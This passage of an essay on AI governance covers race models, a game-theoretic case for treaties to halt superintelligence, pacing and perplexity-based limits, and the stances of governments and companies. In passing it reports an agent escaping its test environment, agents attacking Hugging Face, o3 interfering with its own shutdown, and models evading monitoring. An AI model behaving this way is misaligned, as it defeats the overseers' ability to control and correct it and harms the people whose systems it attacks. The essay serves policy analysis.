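| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

As one would expect, fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer in this model. More surprisingly, it becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's abilities. The leader can then maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, so a team only slightly ahead of a hated rival takes hardly any precautions. This complicates the case for a treaty, because inspectors would show each side how close the other was, and both would still know this if the treaty collapsed. But Armstrong and colleagues add that rivals who coordinate could agree to be more careful than the race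 would otherwise allow, which is the purpose of a treaty.

### A game for two states

A smaller game, with invented numbers, shows when a treaty between two equally matched states could hold. Each state either races to build superintelligence or halts. If both halt, each gets 6 points. If either races and there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 2. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A catastrophe leaves both with −100, and is equally likely whether one state races or both do.

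If the rival halts and p is the chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, or 10 − 110p, while halting is worth 6. Racing is therefore better than halting only if p is below 4/110, or about 3.6 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe | The state's choice | Its points if the rival halts | Its points if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Halts | 6 | 0.98 |
| 1% | Races | 8.9 | 4.94 |
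| 5% | Halts | 6 | −3.1 |
| 5% | Races | 4.5 | 0.7 |

At 1 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both halted than if both raced. A state has reason to keep a promise to halt only if the treaty makes it expect to lose more from cheating than the 2.9 points it would gain.

At a 5 percent risk, each state prefers to halt if the other does. The treaty needs less punishment but a good deal of trust, because a state that halts alone does worst. A state should halt only if it is at least 72 percent sure that its rival will. At a 10 percent risk, it needs to be only 34 percent sure.

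Whether a treaty can hold depends on what governments believe about the risk, and the true risk matters only insofar as it affects those beliefs. A government that put the risk at 0.38 percent, as the median superforecaster did, would want to cheat. One that put it at 5 percent, as the median AI researcher did, would mainly want proof that its rival had stopped. Neither survey asked about a race, however. If the two governments disagree about the risk, the treaty's stability depends on the less worried one.

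The 3.6 percent figure comes from invented payoffs and shouldn't be taken as a finding. If a catastrophe were rated at −30 instead of −100, racing would be worthwhile up to a risk of 10 percent. A state that hated its rival enough to rate losing at −90 would have to be 97 percent sure that the rival would halt too before halting at a 5 percent risk.

The game also leaves out a lot. Real governments can slow down a little, watch each other and change course, whereas the two states in the game choose only once. Nobody knows p, and the companies that would profit from a race help shape what governments believe about it. Two states racing are probably more dangerous than one working alone, which would make halting somewhat more attractive than the table suggests.

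*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic result that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. The two-state game shows how this can happen. If the rival is going to race anyway, a state faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it races or halts, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect which choice is better. Racing is then better unless catastrophe is certain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The game allows either outcome, depending on what each state expects the other to do.

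### Is it too early?

Yann LeCun has compared regulating superintelligence now to regulating transatlantic jets in the 1920s, before anyone had built a jet engine. Engineers made aircraft safe by building them and studying what went wrong. Rules written in the 1920s would probably have restricted the wrong things.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view of the 2023 calls for a pause. He argues that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models about how AI goes wrong.

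He changed his mind for two reasons. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's bold forecast, but the general point about timing doesn't depend on it.

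The comparison with aircraft also assumes that designers get to learn from crashes, which they might not after a takeover. And waiting is risky because a treaty can take years to agree and bring into force. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention before countries signed it in 1993, and it took another four years to come into force. LeCun's argument still has some force against a detailed treaty, because nobody knows what design a dangerous machine would have, and a treaty that covered only today's methods could miss it.

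### Lost cures and growth

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the medicine, a halt to AI development could lead to many similar deaths, and supporters of a treaty can't ignore them.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 20 million more deaths, or about a quarter of 1 percent of everyone alive. By this rough calculation, a ten-year halt would result in 200 million more deaths, and would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 2.4 percentage points.

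If the danger is 0.38 percent, such a halt would do far more harm than good. If it is 20 percent, as the worried group in one of the surveys estimated, the halt would need to remove only about an eighth of the danger to be worthwhile. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt. So would the exemptions in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which would let work on drug discovery continue, though a general-purpose model might find cures that a specialised one would miss. Lost economic growth is harder to include in this calculation. It would hurt poor countries most, although they had no part in creating the danger.

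### Surveillance and authoritarian power

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued for building superintelligence partly because OpenAI expected it to lead to a better world. It also warned that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

At first the surveillance would be fairly narrow. Inspectors would watch chip factories, large data centres and a few thousand specialists, and an ordinary person with a laptop wouldn't notice. But as training methods improved, the authorities would have to watch more people each year or accept a weaker ban. An authoritarian government could also use the rules as a pretext for questioning scientists it disliked. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt lasting decades. A treaty with an expiry date, which all the parties had to renew, would limit the damage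 but give them regular chances to leave.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that highly capable AI would be an excellent tool for surveillance, so a world without a treaty might not be freer. Amodei fears that if democracies don't build powerful AI, only authoritarian states will have it. Like Vinge's objection to bans, this is a stronger argument against one country halting on its own than against a treaty that China has signed and inspectors can check.

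### Cheats and stockpiles

A ban restrains only the states that obey it, so a state that cheats successfully could gain more than it would in an open race. But an honest state should compare a treaty that its rival might break with the race it would otherwise be in. In the two-state game with a 5 percent risk, each state gets 0.7 points if both race. A state that halts gets 6 points if its rival complies and −3.1 if its rival cheats. The honest state therefore does better under the treaty than in an open race unless the chance of its rival cheating is above about 58 percent. However, it would be tempted to cheat itself once it thought that chance was above 28 percent, so inspections have to keep suspicion low as well as catch cheating.

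A pause could also create danger when it ended. If training methods became three times as efficient and the stock of chips doubled every year, then after five years a developer using all the chips could do the equivalent of a training run nearly 8,000 times as large as before. The first developer to resume training after the treaty ended would make a huge jump, with no chance to study the models in between.

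This is a serious fault in a treaty that caps only the size of training runs. Banning research as well would help a great deal. If the ban slowed progress in methods to a tenth of its usual pace, the jump would be about 55-fold, nearly all of it from chips. Governments could reduce the jump further by also limiting chip production, and they could raise the cap in small steps when they were ready to lift it. None of these measures would help if the treaty collapsed suddenly, so a treaty that looks likely to fail may be worse than none.

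### Keeping a lead

Some people would rather have the United States stay ahead of China than bargain with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an actor as racing if its main aim is to speed up its own AI development and reach AGI first. A racing country avoids rules that might slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals. The paper argues that racing faces severe challenges even for people who share much of its advocates' outlook.

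Amodei's position is milder because he wants to use some of the lead to work on safety. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in its ability to produce the best chips in quantity, and that America had no reason to give Chinese AI "a giant boost" during the years that mattered most. The race model partly supports him. In the model, a leader whose rival is far behind has time to be careful, and will be, because it doesn't want a disaster either.

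A national lead doesn't give any one company much room. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Unless the US government restrains all of them, they will race each other despite the lead. A thief who copied a finished AI model could also wipe out much of the lead in an afternoon. Export controls also give China a grievance, which in the model increases enmity and reduces caution. Keeping a lead makes most sense for a government that thinks no agreement with China could be verified.

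### A joint project or stronger defences

A joint international laboratory, like the one Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed, would reduce the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to do this. In their model, reducing the number of bitter rivals from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent when nobody knows anyone's ability.

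Members of a joint laboratory would still need a way to stop everyone else from competing with it, so the proposal also requires a treaty, with all the verification problems of other treaties. The laboratory might also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed ITER, an international fusion reactor, in 1985, and its managers now expect research to begin in 2034. Delay would be welcome for superintelligence, unless it led an impatient member to leave and work alone.

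The laboratory would also concentrate power. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* calls for a balance in which no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest. It adds that the balance is also wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, and that some dangers don't start with malicious people. These concerns are hard to address together, because spreading powerful AI widely protects people from a monopoly but also gives more malicious individuals the means to do harm.

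Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a similar hope, that spreading power widely would let more of the world help build a "resilience ecosystem". Building resilience means fixing software faster, watching for new diseases, keeping manual controls on power grids and using AI to catch other AI. Governments could start now without anyone else's consent, and the work would be useful even if fears about superintelligence proved groundless.

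Such defences might not stop a single surprise attack, like Sable's engineered disease. Better security also wouldn't stop people from voluntarily handing over decisions to machines. A country would want these defences with or without a treaty, so they are a poor reason to reject one.

### Slowing down without stopping

The plan in Amodei's September essay is a middle course, which he calls pacing. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe. He sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

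1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

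Amodei wrote that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. His last step is effectively a treaty, though looser than the one Scher and colleagues want.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes an American law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. It also defends Amodei's idea of a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

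Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. He calls even the industry's best practice "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes part of this when he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Both leading companies have voluntarily delayed some of their work. Lotz reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. These delays set both companies back, though each chose how long its own would last.

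Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on its successors. Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and makes research 20 percent faster. The wait would reduce the quarter's progress by less than 3 percent, since researchers could keep using the older model. If a new model arrived every month and doubled the speed of research, the wait would reduce the month's progress by 23 percent. So the rule slows research little now but would slow it more if self-improvement sped up, provided the company still kept to it. Amodei fairly calls the rule a small first step.

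The critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, particularly under the guidance of the company he thinks is winning. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, but this concerns Amodei's motives rather than his plan. The objection about penalties is much harder to answer, and Amodei seems to accept it in his later call for legislation.

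### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits would apply even to a machine with the right aims. The post argues: "Something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This argument goes further than most discussion of alignment and is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

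OpenAI's post leaves out most of the details. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does suggest something to measure.

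The measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If the model typically gives the fragment of text that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.3 in this example.

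The FLOP limits in the draft treaties become less effective as training methods improve, but perplexity reflects any improvement in prediction, however the developer achieved it. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a better guide than computation.

Comparing companies is harder because perplexity depends on how a model divides text. Suppose one model splits a word into two fragments and gives each a probability of one in ten, while another treats the word as a single fragment and gives it one in a hundred. Both predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 10 and the second 100. Inspectors would have to make every company use the same text and correct for how each model divides it.

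Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss. The most important is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

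凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own graph supports him. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on perplexity would have missed almost all the progress made in that period, when models learned to reason at length and work as agents.

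Kaplan also objects that companies could get around the limit, at almost no cost, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was no weaker. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model aims its makers didn't intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI found much the same about the model that attacked Hugging Face. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous.

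Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear than perplexity or FLOP, but they are much harder for a foreign government to check because inspectors can't measure them by counting chips. Inspectors would have to test the finished model, probably with its safeguards off, and the United States and China would each have to give the other's experts this access to some of their most valuable secrets.

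## Which governments and companies accept limits, and which refuse them?

All of these plans need governments to adopt them. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence in October 2026. Governments that wanted to restrain advanced AI relied on laws written for broader or different purposes, or signed declarations that carry no penalties.

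### The United States

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when world leaders met at the UN in September 2026, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI. Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios had told the UN much the same a year earlier. The public reason is competition. Trump played down the September 2026 warnings about AI by replying, "We're leading China in AI", as quoted in Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

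The administration has been much more willing to control American companies itself. An executive order set up voluntary government reviews of new models before release. Officials then used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, which forced the company to disable them altogether (Miotti, 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare, an American legal publication, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in October 2026. So Washington can quickly take a finished model off the market. But the controls were meant to keep a powerful tool away from foreigners, and Anthropic remained free to train a stronger one.

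Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

The bill would first pause all development of advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar's summary gives no deadline for these steps and does not define "advanced". The pause could be long. The Department of Homeland Security opened about 16 months after the September 2001 attacks, even though it mostly took over existing agencies.

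The sponsors have also been inconsistent about what the ban covers. Their announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", which the summary's definition leaves out. OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in a 2025 experiment, so the announcement's wording might have covered a model already on sale. Under the summary, the agency would instead supervise the removal of this ability, which is a more sensible approach.

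The bill's foreign policy clause would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Congress can declare such a policy, but the president conducts negotiations, and the current president has refused to negotiate. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that its backers want Democratic presidential candidates to take it up. A milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, had a sponsor from each party. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal standards body publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

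Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any bill the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. They would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

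### The United Kingdom

The British bill goes further than the American one in some ways. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield, and that it would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other.

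The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft published by ControlAI, defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is closer to the idea of machine domination than a comparison with human intelligence would be. But like other capability tests, it comes too late to prevent a training run, so most of the draft deals with three kinds of warning sign, called precursors.

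| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from AI chips, and anything ministers add | Make designated suppliers keep a register of customers and report suspicious use |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without real human direction | Require developers to take precautions against improving them |
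| Accelerants | AI that carries out AI research with little human approval | Ban it, with the same penalties as building superintelligence |

The ban on automated research is aimed at recursive self-improvement. It applies only when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could still have AI write all its code if its staff approved each stage. It would be hard to prove afterwards that they had considered the plan rather than just clicked a button.

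A developer could commit the main offence through recklessness, without meaning to build a superintelligence. A court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would be no defence. Individuals could face life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with sales of £100 billion a year, that is £10 billion plus up to nearly £14 million a day. The court would also order the destruction of the model and the hardware used to build it.

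These are severe penalties for offences with vague boundaries. Almost any more capable general-purpose model will be better at finding flaws in software, so a developer would depend heavily on what ministers listed as adequate precautions. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have a strong reason to move its research to California. Sobel answers that the bill would require ministers to pursue an international agreement, but the domestic ban would apply whether or not they secured one.

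On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

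The UK government refused to back the bill, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, had written in a December 2025 answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Lord Leong told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the government would legislate where necessary but without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

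At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the power and data centres to build one and its copyright law makes training a leading language model illegal. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

The copyright half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese interviewed, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Training on other people's work without permission may infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners, which a developer can avoid by buying licences. British copyright law also has limited reach. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in the United Kingdom.

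The point about infrastructure holds only for the largest models. Isambard-AI, the government-funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's power. At half their maximum speed, they would take well over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about four days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training.

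Sobel's bill was due on 13 November for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles. It almost certainly got no debate that day, since bills like this wait behind others on the few Fridays set aside for them. A single MP's objection can block a bill that the House has had no time to discuss. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, led a debate on regulating advanced AI, the first in the Commons chamber according to Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Lake called for binding rules and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international ones. Burnham had already made a vague promise of a "new global code" on AI through the G20, to capture the benefits while being clear about the risks.

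### China

Chinese officials endorse human control of AI in general terms and want more international governance. They sound more open to a treaty than Trump does. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, called for AI always to remain under human control. Stanisland Magazine reports that President Xi used the same phrase at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, though he seems to have been expressing confidence that AI would remain under human control, not calling for it. In July 2025 China published an action plan on AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

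China has not committed in any of these statements to train smaller models or admit inspectors. It is behind in chips, so it gives up little by supporting international rules while the United States refuses them. But it could also be sincere, because in the two-state game a government that worries about catastrophe and expects to lose the race has a good reason to want both sides to halt. The best test would be an American offer of specific limits and inspections, which China would have to accept or refuse.

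The two governments have agreed only that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima in November 2024. This addresses Warwick's old fear of defence systems that launch missiles by themselves, but it was only a statement, with no means of checking the software in a missile command. The two governments' first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint agreement.

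In the autumn of 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI and replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. China is unlikely to welcome Amodei's wish to keep democracies ahead of it, even if it shares some of his fears about AI.

### Groups of states

Smaller countries have been the most eager to sign declarations. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The same day, a scientific panel backed by the UN warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and cited the attack on Hugging Face. António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Within the week, several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

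Neither Finland nor Norway has a company close to building superintelligence, so either country gives up little by promising to keep AI under control, and its promise prevents little unless the United States and China join.

Countries without leading AI companies have one source of influence, access to their markets. Aguirre wants every government to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement. The European Union comes closest to this. Its AI Act covers the makers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever they are based. Those who train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and to order a model off the European market. The Act sets serious penalties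 for handling risks badly, but it does not forbid superintelligence. A laboratory that keeps its most dangerous model for its own research also has less to fear from losing European customers.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to allow outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Even so, Hugging Face could have learned sooner from shared alerts whose agents had broken in.

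On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it. Governments have just missed the deadline he set for rules on autonomous weapons.

### Companies

Three company heads briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim in July. Aguirre reports that they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Under all three measures, governments would learn more about dangerous models, but nobody would have to stop building them. Altman and Amodei have separately proposed ways to slow the most advanced work, but neither accepts a ban.

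Companies had promised before that to stop under some conditions, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes three such promises. Meta wrote in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if a system became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, if they outgrew its protections. Sanders claimed that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. That was harsh on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both since disclosed delays to some of their training. But each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

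In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act and covers the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, which, unlike the code, applies to companies whether or not they agree to it.

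### Campaigners and the public

The best-known call for a ban is a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. This ban would be conditional, unlike Sanders and Casar's, which is permanent. More than 100,000 people signed the statement. According to Marketing AI Institute, they include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

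Some people signed out of concern for fairness as well as extinction. One explained in *the perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Because the statement is only one sentence long and doesn't mention chips, inspectors or penalties, it can unite people who would disagree about almost every clause of a treaty.

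ControlAI is responsible for much of the more detailed campaign. It drafted Sobel's bill, published the letter to Burnham, and supported a House of Lords debate in January 2026. In that debate, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked whether ministers would propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Support from 70 parliamentarians shows that the campaign is persuasive, but it is weaker evidence that they reached the same conclusion independently.

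Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote the June 2026 article calling for a treaty. It appeared in Persuasion, and ControlAI advertised it as appearing in the magazine that carries Francis Fukuyama's column. Some readers may therefore associate the article with Fukuyama, who wrote *The End of History*, but he did not write it.

Miotti proposes that the United States first ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that do the same. The group would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. This is more practical than waiting for every government to agree, but Miotti admits that the US government has little interest in cooperation. He answers that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Miotti does not want nine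 countries to build superintelligence, even if none of them uses it in war, and he argues that they would not control it.

Polls find wide support for caution, though the numbers depend on what people were asked.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 American adults, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% chose either "not until it is proven safe and controllable" or "never" (paraphrased) |
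| YouGov for ControlAI, about 2,300 British adults, January 2025 | Should the law ban developing AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| Gallup with a think tank on technology and national security, American adults, 2025 | Should the government keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |

Campaign groups commissioned the first two polls. The 64 percent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe, and Altman could probably agree with the second group. Gallup found the largest majority even though its question mentioned slower development as a drawback, but it asked about safety rules in general, not a ban. Many respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence before being polled. All three polls predate the attack on Hugging Face,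 which may have made people more cautious. None of the polls shows how many people would still support a halt if it meant fewer new medicines, or if they thought China would cheat.

### What binds and what does not

| | Measure | Who is covered | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents |
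| | American export controls, as used in June 2026 | American AI companies | Keep specified models from foreigners |
| | British copyright law | Anyone training in the UK | Get permission for protected works, or risk a lawsuit |
| **Pledges** | Biden and Xi's statement, 2024 | The United States and China | Keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| | Declaration on human control, September 2026 | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | Keep AI under human control |
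| | *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | The heads of state who issued it | Nothing enforceable |
| | Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts |
| | Companies' promises to pause | Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic | Stop or delay if safeguards fall short, as each company judges |
| **Proposals** | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone in the United States | Permanent ban on superintelligence, temporary pause on advanced AI |
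| | Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Bill | Everyone in the United Kingdom | Ban on superintelligence, controls on its precursors |
| | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Everyone, if governments adopted it | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| | Burnham's global code | G20 members | Not yet specified |
| | Guterres's framework | All UN members | Shared management of risks, with independent oversight |
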